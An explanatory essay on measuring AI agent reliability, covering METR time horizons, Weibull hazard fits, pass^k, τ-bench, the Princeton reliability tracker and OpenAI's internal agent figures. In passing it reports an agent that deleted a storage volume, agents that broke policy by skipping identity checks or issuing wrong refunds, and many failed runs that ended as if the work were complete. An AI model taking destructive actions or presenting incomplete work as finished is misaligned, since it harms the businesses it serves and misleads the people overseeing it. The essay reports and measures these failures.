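Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution. Engineers use it for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and *k* sets its shape. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer something has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

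Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. The strongest models at the time clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, while the human value was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard rate overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value. In Hamilton's February 2026 rerun with newer data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had a λ close to that of people, but people still had a lower *k*.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord now considers a *k* of about 0.6 typical of agents. With that value, agents do better than the half-life curve predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which is bad for a company that wants an agent to do short tasks almost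 perfectly.

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. Writing the Weibull curve in terms of T50 gives S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k), and so

T99 = T50 × 0.0145^(1/k)

If the hazard rate is constant, *k* is 1 and the 99% horizon is 600 minutes × 0.0145, or about 9 minutes. If *k* is 0.6, the multiplier falls to about 0.00086 and the horizon to about 30 seconds.

| With a 50% horizon of 10 hours | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 |
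|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With *k* at 0.6, each additional nine of reliability also divides the horizon by about 46 instead of ten, which would leave this agent with a 99.9% horizon of less than a second.

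The last column, which uses the human value of *k*, shows why such figures shouldn't be taken literally. It implies that a professional who succeeds at ten-hour tasks half the time has a 99% horizon of less than half a second, which is implausibly short. The curve may describe people well enough over minutes and hours, but it can't be trusted that far from the data.

The data consist of successes and failures on separate tasks of different lengths, and do not include when each attempt went wrong. A falling hazard rate is therefore not clear evidence that an agent becomes more dependable as it works. Hamilton nevertheless leans towards this view, and takes the low human *k* to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later.

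A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Overall, 25% of attempts fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second, and 11% of those left fail in the third. The overall hazard rate falls because attempts at the hard tasks mostly fail early, leaving a larger share of easy ones, even though the rate for each task stays constant.

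METR's payments also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up on a task they might not finish, and Kwa and colleagues think this made the human figure understate people's ability. It may explain part of the difference in *k* too, since giving up early would produce a low *k*.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit about equally well. Each fit seven models better than the other did, with a slight overall advantage for METR's. The two curves give nearly the same horizons between 20% and 80% success, but at the highest success rates their horizons differ by a factor of ten to a hundred.

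Ord reports that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic one. For the agent in the example, that would mean about 30 seconds on the Weibull curve and ten minutes on the log-logistic. The factor of 20 depends on how the curves are fitted. A log-logistic curve drawn through the same 50% and 80% points as the Weibull curve in the table would have a 99% horizon of just over a minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but concludes that the data are not enough to choose between the two.

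Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's curve implies that failures almost disappear as tasks get shorter, so a few such failures can distort the whole fit. METR (2026) tested this effect on the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Both estimates moved because the curve could fall more steeply without the easy failures.

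The analyst also tried a curve that caps every agent's success rate at 99.5%, however short the task, so no agent has a 99.9% horizon. The idea came from research suggesting that people fail about one in 100 to one in 200 trivial tasks. The curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would avoid the choice of curve, but METR says it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to distinguish the curves where failures occur about once in 10,000 attempts. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults, because if 1% of them had a broken scoring program that rejected every answer, a perfect agent would score 99%.

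Human time is also a rough measure of difficulty, especially for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A 99% horizon of nine minutes falls within that range, so a small change in the success rate could move the estimate a long way. Errors in the human timings add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that if the timings are systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

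So a company can't learn much from a ten-hour horizon about whether it can leave an agent alone with five-minute refunds. The 50% figure comes from tasks that the agent fails often enough to measure. The company needs to know how the agent performs in a different line of work, on tasks it almost never fails.

### Are the failures random?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every attempt, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. METR reports something in between for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

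On about two-thirds of tasks, GPT-5's six attempts either all succeed or all fail. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, that would happen only about 3% of the time. Whether the agent succeeds therefore depends mostly on which task it is given, and retrying can help only on the remaining third, where results vary.

Compounding can still explain why longer tasks are harder. Suppose the agent can never do one kind of step in 100. A task with 69 randomly chosen steps then has a 50% chance of including that kind of step, as in the original formula, and the agent will fail every time it tries a task that includes one. This fits the idea of an unhandled edge case better than a small chance of error on every step does. It is also more hopeful, provided the company can recognize the impossible tasks beforehand.

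### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested independence more directly, on a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, but accuracy fell as the task went on.

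One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation. The other was that the model was rereading its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the history at chosen rates and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell further as more errors were added. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a page of wrong sums, the most probable continuation is another wrong sum.

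Making the models larger did not fix this, and asking them to check their answers did not fully fix it. Deleting the earlier turns helped, as did using reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 as with an error-free history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because training that rewards correct results may weaken the models' tendency to continue the text, and because the models work out each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

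Reasoning also extended how much a model could do in one go. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked only for the total, none of the models that answered directly could handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. Among reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the compounding formula, those lengths correspond to accuracies of about 99.95% and 99.99% per word, a difference of about 0.04 percentage points.

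GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But the researchers caution that adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, where there are many possible actions and more than one plan may be correct. They consider success at addition necessary for long tasks but not sufficient. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one where agents shop on a simulated website.

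Evidence from METR's tasks also suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed attempts by two older models. Repeating an action that did not work accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but only 2 of 32 for o1, a reasoning model released a year later. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

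An agent can recover from a mistake only if the mistake leaves something to repair. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent whose program crashes during one of these tests can read the error message, rewrite the program and still succeed. Crane's agent could not try again after it deleted the volume. Time horizons therefore probably overstate how long an agent can safely work where one command can destroy a company's records.

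## What do repeated tests of the same agent show?

Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 80% of a shop's test orders. The first always gets the same 80% of orders right and the same 20% wrong. The second has an 80% chance on any order, every time it tries. A test that runs each order once gives both agents the same score. If the shop runs each order five times, the first agent gets 80% of the orders right in all five attempts, but the second does so for only

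0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The shop should prefer the first agent, because the shop can find out which kinds of order fail and send those to an employee. It can't safely leave any kind of order to the second agent, and one success in testing is weak evidence that the agent will succeed for the next customer with the same order.

### pass^k and τ-bench

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. The first refund agent scores 80% on both measures at five attempts, while the second scores 33% on pass^5 and 99.97% on pass@5. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. Pass@k matters when someone can test several attempts and keep one that works, as a programmer can with five versions of a program. A shop can't send five refunds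 and keep the best, so pass^k matters for a refund agent.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes, and average this over the tasks:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs at a task, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the task's pass^2 score is 54%.

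The measure comes from τ-bench, a test developed in June 2024 by Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving a flight, and the agent has to help while following company policies. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

Early results were poor. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25% in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have handled some tasks quite reliably, so it falls somewhere between the two refund agents.

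### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took repeated testing further, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts. People typically answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the ones left after an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50.

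The researchers varied the conditions in several ways:

- They ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set its randomness to zero, so that any remaining variation came from things like rounding and server load.
- They had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- They injected faults into 20% of tool calls, such as timeouts, server errors and cut-off replies.
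- They changed the format of the tools and their data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- They had GPT-4o read the transcripts, look for broken rules, and grade how serious each violation was.

The twelve metrics fall into four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups.

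### Consistency

The central consistency metric, outcome consistency, uses the share of runs that succeed at each task, *p*:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

For the first refund agent, *p* is 1 on some orders and 0 on the others, and both values give a score of 1. For the second, *p* is 0.8 on every order, so its score is 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every task would score 0.

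With only five runs per task, though, the score makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. The second refund agent would get some orders right five times out of five by luck, and those would count as perfectly consistent. On average it would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score about 0.2. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains that the formula is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate the underlying chance. The tracker also corrects a mistake in the study's first version, which gave a zero to every task where the five runs disagreed at all, so outcome-consistency figures from the preprint are too low.

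On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the corrected scores range from 0.58 to 0.84, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if two differ. GPT-5.5's average therefore means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 40% to 60% of the questions. For the agent with the best score, 0.84, the runs must have disagreed on about a sixth to a quarter of the questions.

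An agent can have high outcome consistency and still be inaccurate, because an agent that always fails gets a full score. The least accurate model on GAIA answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly. This measure is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a fault will show up again, but a company choosing an agent would do better to look at pass^k, which counts only successes.

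The study also found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its choice of actions and 0.53 for their order. It scored 0.61 for consistency in its use of resources such as money and time, which corresponds to swings of about half the average and makes budgeting hard.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a different pattern. Across 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks, such as scheduling and data retrieval, agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (0.87 on a similar scale) but varied more in what they entered into those tools (0.69). The difference may come from the tasks, since open-ended web research allows many more routes than scheduling a meeting. Yagubyan's pattern is more worrying for refunds, because an agent that looks up the order, checks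 the policy and issues the refund in the same sequence every time can still enter the wrong amount.

### Broken tools and rephrased requests

The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. Agents seemed to cope very well with broken tools. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their ordinary accuracy when the researchers injected faults.

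The test was easier than a fault rate of 20% suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so an error reaches the agent on only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

of calls. Many of the remaining errors are also of a kind that a second attempt would fix. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice, and leave out, for example, a company reorganizing its database. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, also combines repeated runs with altered tasks and injected faults, but raises the intensity of each in steps, so that testers can see where an agent starts to fail. The idea comes from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps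 working.

Rephrased requests caused more trouble. On GAIA, models kept anywhere from 66% to 100% of their accuracy. The model with the highest overall reliability kept 77%, which implies that its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the same questions contained typos and abbreviations. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading usually leads to the same action. On the open web, the same misreading can lead to an entirely different search.

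Some of the loss may come from the rephrasing. One of the study's examples starts with a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In one rewritten version, the customer asks about Paris, so the agent doesn't have to identify the city. If GPT-4o could accidentally make a question easier, it could presumably also drop a detail the agent needed. That would matter because GAIA requires an answer to match the expected one almost exactly.

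### Confidence

The argument that one rare failure can make an agent unusable holds only if nobody, including the agent, can tell beforehand which cases are dangerous. The study's confidence ratings partly test this, and the researchers scored them in two ways.

Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. An agent that gives 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the shop decide which refunds to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With good discrimination, a shop could let the agent handle the half of the orders that the agent was most sure about and have employees check the rest.

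Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models are worse. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence is closer to its overall accuracy, but is little better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Even on τ-bench, discrimination improved from a low base. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a discrimination of 0.57. For most of the models, excluding the tasks with the lowest confidence did not noticeably raise accuracy on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

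These ratings came after the agent had finished, which would be too late for a refund because the money would already be gone. The study did not test whether an agent would do better or worse if asked to predict its success before acting. The researchers used simple ratings because those are what most companies can get from a commercial model, whose inner workings they can't inspect. Other methods, such as having a separate model review the work, might identify failures better.

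### Violations

On τ-bench, the GPT-4o judge checked for rule violations such as changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of its τ-bench conversations. The study weights minor violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1, and GPT-5.2's violations averaged 0.625. The researchers describe severe violations as rare overall, but 26 tasks run five times each make only 130 conversations. A severe violation that happened once in 1,000 conversations would have about a one-in-eight chance of appearing in a sample of that size. GPT-4o, which judged the conversations, dates from 2024 and is less capable than many of the agents it assessed. The researchers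 list this kind of judging among the study's limitations.

### Two years of progress

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that about two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists scores for two pairs of models released about a year apart:

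| Test | Older and newer model | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 |

Accuracy rose by much more than reliability in every row, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. Most models already score above 0.9 on robustness, so a third of the overall reliability score has little room to improve. It might be fairer to compare how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score each newer model closed. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed half of its predecessor's failures but only about a fifth of its shortfall in reliability. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash removed about half of both. So the conclusion seems sound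 for open-ended research tasks but weaker for customer service. The researchers partly recognize this when they call the gains on τ-bench moderate.

The τ-bench figures are also fragile. There are only 26 tasks, so an agent that gets one more right every time gains almost four percentage points in accuracy. Removing faulty tasks also made a large difference, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's reliability was 0.74 on the original 50 tasks and 0.81 on the 26 sound ones, a bigger increase than the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Much of the change was in predictability, because an agent that is confident of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

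The researchers used a single harness for each test, and another might have produced different results. When they audited the GAIA harness, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a file or from websites that had copied the test, and that every task with a spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing. They fixed these problems for the final version. The missing component would have made the agents look more consistent, since failing every time earns the same consistency score as succeeding every time. Setting the models' randomness to zero probably also made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings companies normally use. The newest model in the study is from May 2026, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

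### Is reliability just more capability?

Reliability needs its own measure as long as agents fail at all, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a company, as the two refund agents do. A separate measure would be unnecessary for an agent that was always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it almost irrelevant in practice. Agents still fail on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

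This is a good answer to the claim that measuring accuracy is enough, but it does not settle whether agents become more consistent as they become more capable, well before they are perfect. A later study, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), found one example where they did. It tested agents on diagnosing the causes of software faults, with three runs per case. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only two to seven percentage points, but reduced the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%.

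Higher accuracy alone does not explain that drop. Sol solved about 87% of cases per run with Codex, one of the agent programs in the study. If its chance of solving every case had been 87%, its three runs would have disagreed on about 34% of cases, more than they did. Most of its failures were therefore on the same cases each time, much like those of the first refund agent.

### Twenty attempts at the same task

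In a larger study, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary office work. They built 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and staff support. In one type of task, a customer asks to change or refund part of an order. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent made every required change to the records and no others.

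| Model | Success on one attempt | pass^20 | Tasks it always passed | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

(The pass^20 column can be higher than the share of tasks that a model always passed because Li and colleagues estimate it by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes out of 20 still adds 36% of a full pass.)

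GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are real models that closely resemble the two refund agents. A company that ran each task once would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded slightly more often. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, compared with 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed 147 tasks every time, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company can recognize those tasks in advance and send them to employees, GPT-6 Astra is a much better choice for working alone. If someone can check each result and try again, GPT-5.6 Sol may be more useful, because it passed 440 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for GPT-6 Astra.

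Newer models were not always more consistent. GPT-5.4 had a pass^20 of 30.6%, well above its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, and was also slightly more accurate. Averages can also hide weak areas. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts in retail but only 8% in car insurance, where the rules and records were different.

On average, 80% of failures involved an agent that did not recover from a tool's error message, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. These figures may overstate the problem, because the researchers gave each failure one label and checked for this one first. In one example, a newly promoted employee with read-only access to a system asks for permission to make changes. He is entitled to it, but the tool rejects the agent's request because he already has access. Trying again would not help. The agent would have to work out that his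 existing access caused the rejection and find another way to upgrade it. Errors like this may explain why agents that handled timeouts so well in the Princeton tests still had trouble with tools here.

Checking only for crashes and error messages would have missed most of the failures. In a sample of about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% had changed something in the records and ended normally, as if the work were complete. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

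Some of the variation came from the test setup rather than the agents. A language model played the customer, and two AI judges found that about 6% of its follow-up messages contained claims that its instructions did not support. Li and colleagues also counted system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures, and one such error in 20 attempts is enough to move a task from "always" to "sometimes". The pass^20 scores may therefore somewhat understate the models' own reliability, although agents in real use also face customer mistakes and failed connections.

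An agent's results can vary between runs of the same task, and the measured rate of variation can also differ between series of runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one of Anthropic's Sonnet models five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so for half of the tasks it passed, a single run could have shown a failure. Its results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks. In a separate series with the same settings, on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46%.

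## Do more capable models fail less often in rare cases?

A company whose agent fails now and then could wait for a better model. Whether this works depends on three separate claims. The first is that bad failures become rarer as models improve. The second is that they become rarer as fast as capability grows, which would let a company judge reliability from progress on ordinary tests. The third is that they soon become rare enough for the agent to work alone. Suppose an agent used to wipe a shop's records once in 1,000 refunds and its successor does so once in 2,000. Failures are rarer, but the shop still can't use the new agent if its break-even rate is 1 in 10,000.

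### The trend in time horizons

The main evidence that reliability improves along with capability comes from METR's time horizons. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If that is right, an agent's 99% horizon doubles whenever its 50% horizon does, even though nobody can measure the 99% horizon well.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the time the 50% horizon takes to double, before and after METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026:

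| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the top row of the last column uses their original scores.)

Growth has sped up in both columns. But the columns cover mostly the same models, and the second shows faster growth largely because METR changed the tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31.

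Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler allowed for these errors, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR's more skilled contractors took on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

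*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a guess that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026: the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous Opus model, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated, and METR's public chart carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

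The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.6, a year later, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon just over fourfold.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the figures for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain. When METR redid the fit with that model's failures on the shortest tasks counted as successes, the two horizons came much closer to growing in parallel. But a company that wants to leave an agent alone with easy tasks cares most about failures on those tasks, so it has little reason to ignore them.

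### How long each extra nine would take

Suppose METR is right and all the horizons double together. On a task much shorter than an agent's 50% horizon (T50), the Weibull curve makes the failure rate roughly proportional to

(t / T50)^k

Each doubling of T50 therefore divides the failure rate by 2^k. To add one more nine, the horizon has to double

log₂(10) / k ≈ 3.3 / k

times. That is 3.3 doublings if the hazard rate is constant (*k* = 1), and 5.5 if *k* is 0.6, the value that Ord considers typical of agents.

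| If the 50% horizon doubles every | One more nine, constant hazard | One more nine, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 21 months | 36 months |
| 131 days | 14 months | 24 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |

A refund agent that fails badly once in 1,000 refunds would reach the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000 in ten months to three years if its bad failures fell at the same rate as its ordinary ones. That is a long time to wait for a feature, but short by the standards of aviation or surgery. If bad failures do fall that fast, the optimists have a strong case.

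Greater capability might not bring very high reliability. METR's alternative curve caps every agent's success rate at 99.5%, so under it no agent would reach 99.9%, even if time horizons kept doubling indefinitely.

### Rare cases that nobody trained for

Better models should also help with rare cases in particular. Conventional software handles a rare case only if a programmer thought of it, but a language model can often work out a case its developers never considered, because it has learned about the parts separately. For example, a model that can work with exchange rates, gift balances and refund tools has a fair chance of detecting that one request can't return two currencies.

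This matters when there are too many rare cases to handle one at a time. In the earlier example, 2,000 kinds of odd request made up 2% of a shop's refunds. If one model mishandles half of those kinds and its successor mishandles a twentieth, these failures drop from 1% of all refunds to 0.1%, without anyone having to list the kinds. The study of software faults found something similar on a small scale, since its stronger model was far more consistent from run to run than its weaker one.

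The size of the improvement depends on what models are learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

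METR turned to such work in its update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues. The update concerns skills that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes its design. METR added much longer tasks than before, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. (Newsroom America also states that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. METR's figure for that plot was seven months, and about four fits only the more recent models.)

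In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Processing a refund is very different from designing a test of AI, but the two-currency order also requires judgment without feedback. If the agent refunds only the card payment, no error message appears, and the shop may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever. A model can become excellent at repairing programs, where a failed test immediately reveals a mistake, without becoming equally good at noticing problems that trigger no warning.

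### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tasks chosen because software can score them. Figures from real work are scarcer, and the most detailed come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of tasks agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

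The averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs watching a training run for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate. That is harsher than OpenAI's measure, because the 75% may include jobs that an agent completed after a person stepped in.

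Such help was common earlier in the year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's figures up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, more than 70% of tasks succeeded in total, including the 35% that agents finished unaided. But OpenAI has since changed its methodology, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

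The published percentages allow a rough check on whether high-reliability horizons grow in step with the 50% horizon. METR's curve can be rewritten as

success / (1 − success) = (h / t)^β

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Two success rates at two lengths are enough to work out *h* and β. If 2.8 hours stands for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one (their geometric midpoints), the results are:

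| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's trend since 2023. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed. Success rose much on long tasks, but the curve of success against task length also became flatter, which leaves more failures among short tasks.

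The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie well outside the range of the data. Rounding alone could put them anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October. Those ranges allow for a real improvement, but not one as large as the improvement at 50%.

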